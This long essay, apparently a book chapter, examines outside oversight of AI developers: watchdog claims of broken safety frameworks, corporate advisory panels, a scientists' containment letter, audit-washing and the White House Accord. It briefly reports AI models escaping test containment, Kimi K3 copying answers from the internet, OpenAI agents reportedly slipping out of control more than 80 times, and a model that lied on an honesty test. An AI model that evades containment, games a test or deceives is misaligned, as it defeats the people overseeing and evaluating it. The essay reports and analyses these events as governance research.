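The reviewers' most useful finding in the July edition is probably that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios put this finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones, without accepting anyone's weighting of the grades.

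### Accusing a company of breaking the law

Comparing documents can also lead to the far more serious claim that a company broke the law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog with no access to a company can now allege a violation by comparing the company's published promises with its published conduct.

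The Midas Project did this in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had classified the new model's hacking ability as High. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place, and concluded that the company had broken its own rules and therefore the law.

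OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Its indirect tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing long tasks alone, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the rule ambiguous.

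The documents support most of the steps in this accusation. OpenAI wrote the rule, applied the High label itself, and did not claim to have used the disputed safeguards. The last step, that this broke the law, depends on how a court would read the rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but they tend to interpret penalties narrowly, so a judge could side with either party. *Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher up. The Midas Project and OpenAI were already in conflict. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group in 2025 for its communications with journalists and others, according to The Decoder. That history is a reason to read the group's evidence carefully, but it doesn't change the framework's wording.

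The group has made similar allegations against other companies, with evidence of varying strength. Gallagher sets out these allegations on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The case against xAI is the most straightforward. xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. Readers can judge that excuse without any special knowledge. (Gallagher also writes that a later xAI model had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. This must mean its rate of lying, and a watchdog that accuses companies of carelessness should be careful about such details.)

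The case against Google relies on inference. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety tests applied. It later said it had also run additional tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an untested new model. The timing makes this plausible, but only someone inside Google could confirm it.

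In September 2026 The Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI, this time over missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to meet the law's requirements, promising to assess each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's published safety documents gave no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its safety work, and that the new one described how this work met legal requirements. According to The Midas Project, however, the older document does not cover loss of control.

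This second accusation depends less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence, since anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the public document. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and it did not say whether it had in the statements that Forlini quotes. A watchdog would be safest writing that OpenAI promised to assign tiers and has published none, and that the watchdog believes this breaks the law. Before publishing, it should also ask OpenAI whether the tiers exist.

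No authority appears to have ruled on either accusation by the end of November 2026. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September it opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

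The suit does not prove that The Midas Project was right, because it concerns different conduct. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the watchdog's argument, but no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

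The complaint also shows how much a watchdog can miss when it has only public documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even the state, which can demand records, complained that OpenAI had mostly sent it public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

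## Giving advice without the power to decide

Once a group trusts its conclusion, it can present it to the people who can act on it. Advisory panels regularly do this, but the decision belongs to someone else.

Companies appoint some panels to advise them. Other panels appoint themselves, and some groups form only to sign an open letter. An appointed panel's influence comes mainly from information, because the company shows it plans that outsiders haven't seen. Its members' reputations also give the company credibility, which they can withdraw by resigning. A self-appointed panel has no inside information and no seats to resign from, so it relies on its members' standing and on press attention. The signatories of an open letter rely on the same things, but they usually go back to their ordinary work afterwards, and often nobody is responsible for following up.

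### Nine days at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions such as the use of face recognition. Its members included a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary. He had no fixed agenda for the council and told a conference that Google wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (The Japan Times, 2019).

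On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Three days later Google closed the council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

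The council ended before publishing any advice, so it did not change Google's products. The employees had more effect than the council's members, despite having no seat on it.

People can reasonably disagree about whether James belonged on the panel. An employee could argue that someone who opposes equal treatment for people the technology might harm should not advise on fairness. A defender could reply that a panel meant to offer diverse perspectives needs conservatives, who make up a large part of the public. Google could not easily answer either side because it had published the members' biographies but no rule for choosing them.

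### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that influenced it for several years. In 2019 the company announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras, as the board had recommended. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other successes. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and set up a coalition of community leaders after the board insisted that communities, rather than the police, should be Axon's ultimate customers. The resigning members had reason to stress their own influence, but Axon announced its decision on face recognition well before they fell out with the company.

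The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot program, in which police would have used the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot program would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, soon after the school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. The company had never consulted the board about this use, and board members had pleaded with it to hold back. Nine of them resigned four days later. They accepted that they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had broken its commitment to consult them.

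Only eight members had voted against the pilot. If the board had 12 members, as Policing Project later reported on behalf of the nine, at least one person who had supported the pilot also resigned. That would suggest that members objected to the new plan, or to how Axon had announced it, more than to the idea of an armed drone. (Some press reports counted 13 members, in which case the ninth may simply not have voted.)

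Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called it unfortunate that members of the company's ethics board had resigned before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, answered that Smith's "necessary public dialogue" had meant "jumping over the head of the board". Friedman's complaint seems fair, since the drone was years from completion and Axon had no reason to skip a meeting.

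Axon paused the project (Police Magazine, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). The resignations probably helped, but so did a public outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose lawyer Jennifer Lynch was among the nine, thanked the people who had protested on social media and described the plan as thwarted only "for now". That caution was justified, because Axon later bought a company that makes military drones (The Markup, 2023). By then the nine no longer had what they called an "unparalleled view" of what Axon was considering building.

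### A rival to Facebook's board

In September 2020, about 25 academics, journalists, politicians and civil rights leaders formed the Real Facebook Oversight Board (Solon, 2020, *While Facebook works to create an oversight board*). Facebook had first mentioned the idea of an official board to review its decisions about what people could post in April 2018, and was still preparing it. The day before the rival launched, the official board said it would start work in the second half of October, nearly a year late and probably too late to review cases about the US election on 3 November, according to NDTV.

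The rival's founder, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, called it "an emergency response", as Engadget reported. Its members included a former president of Estonia and Facebook's former head of election integrity for political advertising. They planned to hold their first meeting on Facebook's live video service.

The name "Real Facebook Oversight Board" was a large part of the group's strategy. Rappler (2020), whose editor Maria Ressa was a member, wrote that the name alone cast doubt on the legitimacy of a board so close to the company it was meant to oversee. Avery and Liberatore noted that Facebook had no duty to follow the group's decisions, and the group hoped to have an effect through public scrutiny instead. Until the election, members would use their own platforms to "expose" how Facebook spread extreme content and misinformation, according to a *New Yorker* passage reprinted in The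 Citizens' *Real Facebook Oversight Board featured in The New Yorker* (2020).

This was a legitimate campaign, but calling the group a "board" could easily have misled people who hadn't followed the dispute. A board usually hears both sides before it decides, and these members had announced their conclusions in advance. The group did give reporters well-informed critics to call in the weeks before the election. There is no clear evidence that it changed any particular decision at Facebook, and it can't take credit for the official board's start date, which was already public.

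### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight experts to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect users' emotions and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, but the company remains "responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had already consulted some of them about parental controls. It credits them with helping to choose which controls to build first and with making its messages to parents more caring.

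Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

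The members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times reportedly classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them.

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. The council may deserve some credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts advisers among those who pushed back, but *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions only staff and investors, and adds that OpenAI was dropping side projects at the time. The company said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. This is close to the council's main worry, so the council's argument may have influenced the decision even if its vote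 did not.

OpenAI's page about the council now lists six members instead of eight and gives no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone left over the dispute.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists responded to the summer's break-ins with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). By 19 October it had 499 signatures, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made three recommendations:

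- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt very reliable containment, and should at first keep these models off the internet by default.
- An international body should set standards for safely giving models more access than that, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

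Some of the coverage made the letter sound stronger than it is. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, says the signatories argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. Mandatory reporting implies something like this, but the argument isn't in the letter. The proposed body also wouldn't "oversee" AI in the usual sense, because the signatories didn't ask for it to have the power to inspect a developer or stop a test.

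A register would still be useful, particularly an international one. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from the internet. Outsiders who want to compare such cases now depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

Some testers, including the head of Irregular, think a realistic hacking test sometimes needs an internet connection. The letter's proposal partly allows for this, since isolation is only the initial default and the new body would write rules for connected models. But nobody knows how long setting up that body would take, and the letter contains no guidance for these testers in the meantime.

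Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories had themselves written that one could see the incidents as a lapse in ordinary cybersecurity, so someone who agrees with LeCun could support most of what they asked for.

No government appears to have created the body by the end of November 2026. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the Trump administration opposes binding rules. The EU's technology chief had told Reuters a few days before the letter that existing European law was sufficient. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators and let the US government halt development.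 He had made similar calls since September, so this one is poor evidence that the letter worked.

According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research made headlines but did not slow the industry. The October letter has better prospects because its demands are smaller. A company can disconnect its own tests without waiting for its rivals, and others can check whether it promised to. Some signatories can also raise the subject in official meetings. Gillian Hadfield, for example, had recently joined the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

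### How advisory bodies fail

Companies often ask for advice after they have decided to build a product. Advisers can still improve the details, as OpenAI's did with the messages to parents, and this is worth doing if everyone understands that their role is limited to that. The company misleads the public when it lets people think the panel considered whether to build the product.

A company that picks advisers for their reputations gets a panel that looks impressive in an announcement but may lack the knowledge it needs. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reports that OpenAI's council included well-known researchers on technology and mental health but no suicide prevention expert, although suicides were among the gravest harms that people had linked to ChatGPT.

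Confidentiality can hide disagreement. The public learned of the OpenAI council's unanimous objection from a newspaper, weeks after the meeting. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to share what came out of the work but did not say members could publish anything themselves. Axon's board was at least writing a public report, though the company acted before it was finished. Companies need some secrecy, since few would discuss an unfinished product with people who might describe it to a competitor. This justifies protecting technical details and launch dates, but it is a poor reason to hide their advisers' unanimous objection.

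Experts may also end up speaking for people who never chose them. The scientists' letter concerns damage to critical infrastructure, which could affect almost anyone, but it proposes that governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity design the new body. It proposes no role in that work for the organisations whose systems the models broke into, or for the hospitals and power companies that might be next. Axon's board handled this better by pressing for a separate group of community leaders, though that group was also only advisory.

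Resignation is the strongest threat that appointed advisers have, and they can carry it out only once. Suppose a board changes one in five of the decisions it advises on and expects to advise on ten more. If its members resign over one decision, they give up about two later changes for a chance of stopping this one. That may be right if the decision is bad enough, as the nine who resigned at Axon evidently thought. But once its critics have left, a company has less to fear from going ahead with a similar plan later, and members who stay may find it harder to argue with a company that has just shown it can manage without their colleagues. A board therefore needs milder steps that it can repeat, such as publishing an objection.

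### What they do well

Despite these failures, a panel can act much faster than a legislature. Axon gave up face recognition on its cameras without a new law requiring it, and the Real Facebook Oversight Board began work before Facebook's official board did. The scientists published their letter three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

An appointed panel can also speak more frankly than a regulator, since its criticism carries no fine and can stay informal. An executive may show advisers a half-formed idea that she would keep from an inspector. The company can drop the idea easily at that stage, but after an announcement it has to consider customers, investors and its leaders' pride.

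Advisers also meet the decision-makers. Axon's board had more than a year to question the armed drone, while an outside campaigner could have opposed it only after the company announced it. The four members who voted for the pilot presumably thought that a weapon that might replace some police shootings deserved a trial, and they could argue this privately with colleagues who disagreed, which a public campaign seldom allows.

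### Terms to settle before joining

A prospective member has the most bargaining power before the company announces her name. She should ask for these terms in writing:

- The company must bring certain matters to the panel before it approves or announces them, such as any product that can injure people. A new use of an old product counts as a new matter. If the company skips this step, members may say so publicly.
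- Members see the evidence that staff have, including bad test results. A council can't judge an adult mode without the error rate of the age checks.
- The company answers each recommendation in writing within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and gives its reasons. After a year anyone with the replies can count how often it followed the advice.
- The panel and its individual members may publish their disagreement without approval. The company may remove trade secrets and personal data, but not the vote or the reasons for it.
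- The company pays a fixed budget in advance, enough for the panel to hire its own researcher or lawyer. Members' fees don't depend on what they recommend.
- Members serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company can remove one only for stated misconduct. It publishes how it chose them and announces every departure. If it closes the panel early, the panel may still publish a final report.
- Members who resign may explain why, and they agree among themselves beforehand what would make them do it.

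No company is likely to accept all of these terms, and some objections would be fair. The company is liable for the product, so it has to make the final decision. It would also soon stop sharing most of its plans with a panel that published every minor disagreement. If a member can get only one of these terms, she should probably choose the right to publish dissent, since she can use it to expose a breach of the others. Axon's promise to consult its board failed because the company could break it without consequence until nine people resigned.

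Self-appointed groups have nobody to bargain with, but they still need rules on who may speak for the group, who pays for it, and whether it is judging a company or campaigning against it. People who write open letters should name someone to follow up and set a date for reporting which organisations have done what they asked. The October letter lists contacts for journalists but gives no reporting date.

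## When outside groups take the place of others

An outside group can do careful, honest work and still leave the public less protected if its existence leads people to stop asking for something better. This displacement is hard to prove because the evidence would be a law that nobody wrote or a second evaluator that nobody invited. Experiments support some of the ways it could happen, but others are little more than reasonable worries.

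### Voluntary checks and the demand for law

A minister who hears that independent experts already test new AI models may work on another bill instead. Companies can use this to their advantage. The political economist Neil Malhotra argued in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may try to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary by doing more than the law requires. One of his examples is stock market circuit breakers, which pause trading and may prevent a tax.

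Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. Telling participants about fairly modest voluntary environmental programs run by companies made all three groups less likely to want strict government regulation.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz reported finding it only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they wrote a little more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them did.

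These experiments are good evidence about attitudes but only indirect evidence about laws. Someone who tells a researcher that a voluntary program is enough may change her mind after an accident. The programs also consisted of companies restraining themselves, which is different from outside evaluation. A METR report that faults a developer may well increase the demand for regulation. The finding should apply best to industry-wide schemes that the public hears about mainly as a promise by the companies.

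A voluntary check that delays a law can still be worth having if it achieves enough in the meantime. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how firms, activists and regulators respond to each other, found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

Suppose AI models cause ten serious accidents a year, a voluntary check would cut this to eight, and a law would cut it to four. Without the check, the law has a 30% chance of passing each year, so the average wait is about 3.3 years. During the wait there are six more accidents a year than under the law, or about 20 in total. With the check there are only four extra accidents a year. But if the check also lowers the law's yearly chance of passing to 20%, the average wait is five years and the total is again 20. At 15%, the total is about 27, and the public would have been better off without the check.

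Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, but the example shows that an evaluator can't defend a voluntary check only by pointing to the accidents it prevented. The evaluator also has to consider whether the check makes a law more or less likely, and a frank report might make one more likely.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of an audit to make a company look accountable when the audit could not have exposed the problems people are worried about. The word comes from "greenwashing", which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is. False assurance can arise by accident, but in audit-washing someone exploits it, possibly without the auditor's knowledge.

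Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this could happen. A developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls within a narrow agreed scope, and the firm issues a favourable report. Customers then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the main risks were outside its scope. It would be worse if the same firm had helped to design the controls. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but her example doesn't depend on that.

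Audit-washing makes displacement more harmful because the public may lose a law and get nothing in return. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that private initiatives that crowd out regulation can be beneficial because they are cheaper to run, but only if the companies are serious about them.

An evaluator can partly protect itself by stating in the first sentence of its report what it did not examine, and by insisting on a contract that lets it publicly correct the client's press release. A group that keeps quiet about a misleading description to save its relationship with the client shares responsibility for misleading people.

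### The White House Accord

The largest voluntary scheme so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
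- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories did not name the auditors or say what they must test. As Desai points out, they also left open who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet its commitment by giving an evaluator six desks and access to its internal systems for months, or apparently by getting a two-week review from a consultant it already employs for other things.

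The signatories have since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Outsiders can now check whether each company has an auditor, but they still have no agreed way to judge the quality of the audit.

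There is a good argument that the Accord substitutes for law. Six of the leading American AI companies signed it, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). People with that confidence may see less need for regulation. Trump had also repeatedly rejected binding safety requirements, so a voluntary agreement suited him.

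But the Accord could also make a law more likely. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that already pays an auditor loses little from a law that requires one, and it gains if its competitors have to pay too. OpenAI supports a measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which includes registered outside evaluators. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warns that this draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. A federal law could therefore replace stricter state rules.

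The Accord has not ended the demand for regulation. Five weeks after the signing, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centers, though, so many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about audits. Crowell & Moring also found support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but expected divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what the new Congress would do.

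None of this shows what voters or lawmakers would have wanted without the Accord. The clause about codifying the Accord is weak evidence that the companies accept some regulation, because it commits nobody to anything. Their support for particular bills is better evidence, but they may prefer a mild federal law to several strict state ones. So far there is no clear case of the Accord causing a bill to fail or leading to a law.

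### How the first evaluators become the default

The Accord's timetable may favour the evaluators that developers already know. A company that agrees on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the month has four weeks to find one, negotiate access and sign a contract, so most companies would probably choose a group they had worked with before. The same few outside organisations already appear in different developers' system cards, and each new job gives them experience that a newcomer can't get.

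This isn't necessarily bad for quality, since an evaluator that knows a company's systems wastes less time. The greater danger is the terms the first evaluator accepts. If it lets the developer approve its report, the developer can tell the next evaluator that this is normal practice. An evaluator that refuses will then look difficult, and the developer can easily find one that agrees. SecureBio's current work at Anthropic, which Anthropic has to approve before publication, could set such a precedent for other small groups.

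Early evaluators can also improve the terms for everyone else. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the company no veto over what METR publishes, and because the terms are public, other evaluators can now ask for the same. An evaluator that keeps its contract secret may get slightly better conditions for itself, but it makes bargaining harder for the next group.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool of auditors from which firms are appointed to each audit according to their expertise. This would weaken the advantage of being first, provided someone other than the developer appoints the firms and new groups can join the pool.

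### Whose risks get tested

The White House Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a court to stop a model only if the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Both lists closely match what the best-known evaluators test. Those evaluators share many funders, and much of their staff entered the field because they worried about catastrophe.

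Elected politicians have broader concerns than the Accord covers. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to take up frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare and civil rights. That Congress would be interested in a system that wrongly rejects job applicants, but an auditor could do everything the Accord mentions without examining such a system.

Evaluators can defend testing for catastrophic harms rather than discrimination. A harm that could kill thousands of people deserves priority, and few people have the skills to test for it. A group of biologists would achieve little by switching to audits of hiring software. But a minister or customer who hears that a model has passed independent safety tests may assume that someone checked for discrimination too. A group can reduce this risk by listing the harms it did not test for and referring people with questions about those harms to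 someone who does test for them.

Experts may also speak in place of the people most at risk. The field's most thorough study of this is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them. They surveyed this group anonymously, received 152 responses, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

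One of their six main recommendations was that auditors should directly involve the people most likely to be harmed by a system, which suggests that this wasn't routine. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and proposed standard ways to report harm. These measures would help auditors involve the people affected, because someone who doesn't know that software rejected her application can't tell an auditor about it.

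The study's respondents were mostly auditors or people close to the field, so their answers are better evidence of what they think about involving harmed people than of what harmed people want. They may also have cared more about the subject than those who didn't respond. And in 2022 the field was more concerned with hiring and face recognition, for example, than with models that could design a weapon.

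People rejected by a hiring system know things about it that its auditors don't. Nobody has yet experienced an AI-designed pandemic, and hospital staff can't tell a biologist which laboratory questions to put to a model. But they could say which disruptions would be hardest to recover from, and an evaluator could use this to decide what to test first.

### The competition for staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough first estimate. One regulator could therefore need about as many people as Brundage and colleagues think now work in the entire field.

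In those conditions, an outside group that hires five good testers may leave a government institute without them. The group can often offer more freedom to publish and faster hiring. But there is little evidence that outside groups are the main reason public institutes lose staff. After the chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, resigned in 2026, Liam Byrne, the head of a parliamentary committee, asked ministers whether they would review their rules on moves between senior public roles and major technology companies. He was worried about the companies, which can pay far more than a charity.

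Training new people would do more to solve this than telling groups not to hire. For example, an outside group could train two beginners for every expert it hires from a public institute, and lend some of those beginners to the institute.

### A public institute that needed permission

The UK AI Security Institute has a mandate, a large budget and capable staff, but in September 2026 it lost early access to some of the most important models. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to some American organisations. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

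Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official said the government wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

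The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models, and it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the reversal is less well confirmed than the request.

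The institute had no right to the companies' models, so a request from another government was enough to end its access, although nobody had legally forbidden the companies to share them. Meanwhile METR, an American nonprofit, published an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. METR had done nothing to push the institute aside, but a private group can become the main source of outside knowledge about a model just because a public body has lost its access. British ministers would then depend on whatever that group was allowed to publish.

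The episode is also a reason not to leave everything to governments. The White House had its own reasons to decide who saw the models first, and another government might hide a dangerous result to protect a favored domestic company. If private evaluators keep their own access, a government has to silence more people to hide such a result.

### Which steps belong to public bodies

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries to find a way to divide the work. They split an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the public body only judges the auditors.

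The researchers found that public bodies do more when the potential harm to outsiders is high, the risk is very uncertain, the information is highly sensitive, and a company's claims are costly to check. They also do more when a few large companies dominate the market. Most of these conditions apply strongly to advanced AI, but not equally for every kind of audit.

| Kind of work | Who should do it, according to Stein and colleagues | An example from 2026 |
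|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical tests with inside access to a model | Public bodies, directly | Apollo Research and METR, under agreements with OpenAI |
| Tests through ordinary access to a model | Private evaluators, under public oversight | Vals AI, with no public overseer |
| Audits of a company's governance | Private auditors, under public oversight | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, with no public overseer |

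If the study is right, private groups now do the part of the work that governments have kept for themselves in other dangerous industries. The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work, so it doesn't prove that this is a mistake. Nine cases from one country also can't settle what would be best for AI. Governments may have taken over aviation safety for political reasons that have little to do with good audits.

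It is still a useful guide to what an outside group should be ready to hand over. A private evaluator with inside access could write its tests so that a public institute could rerun them, and ask the developer to let the institute see the full results. Stein and colleagues also recommend that evaluators develop tests on open models and share their methods, and that public institutes review others' audits. A review costs much less than a full audit, so an institute could start with reviews while it hires.

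### The argument that evaluators do more harm than good

Some campaigners who want to prevent human extinction think evaluation should get no more money, and that it may be best to stop it. They argue that a dangerous result is useful only if somebody then has to act on it. Since nobody has to, they think the money and talent that go into testing would achieve more in a campaign for laws.

The campaigners also object to where evaluators put the burden of proof. Leading AI experts have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is and when it might happen. The campaigners conclude that a developer should have to prove its research safe before continuing. An evaluator who looks for dangerous abilities instead accepts that the developer may continue until someone finds them. Finding nothing doesn't show that the model is safe, as the British institute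 itself acknowledges.

Defenders of evaluators reply that some laws now exist, including in the EU, California and New York, and that more will come. It is hard to pass a law that requires a test nobody knows how to run. If capable evaluators already exist, lawmakers need only make developers work with them. Lawmakers could instead set up a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political support, and the agency might become slow and ineffective.

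The defenders point to medicines to show that the burden of proof can shift gradually. American drug makers had to provide evidence of safety from 1938, but of effectiveness only from 1962, after another disaster and decades of work under the earlier law. This supports the idea that modest rules can grow into strict ones. But the change took decades, and the campaigners fear a disaster that would kill everyone before stricter laws could be passed.

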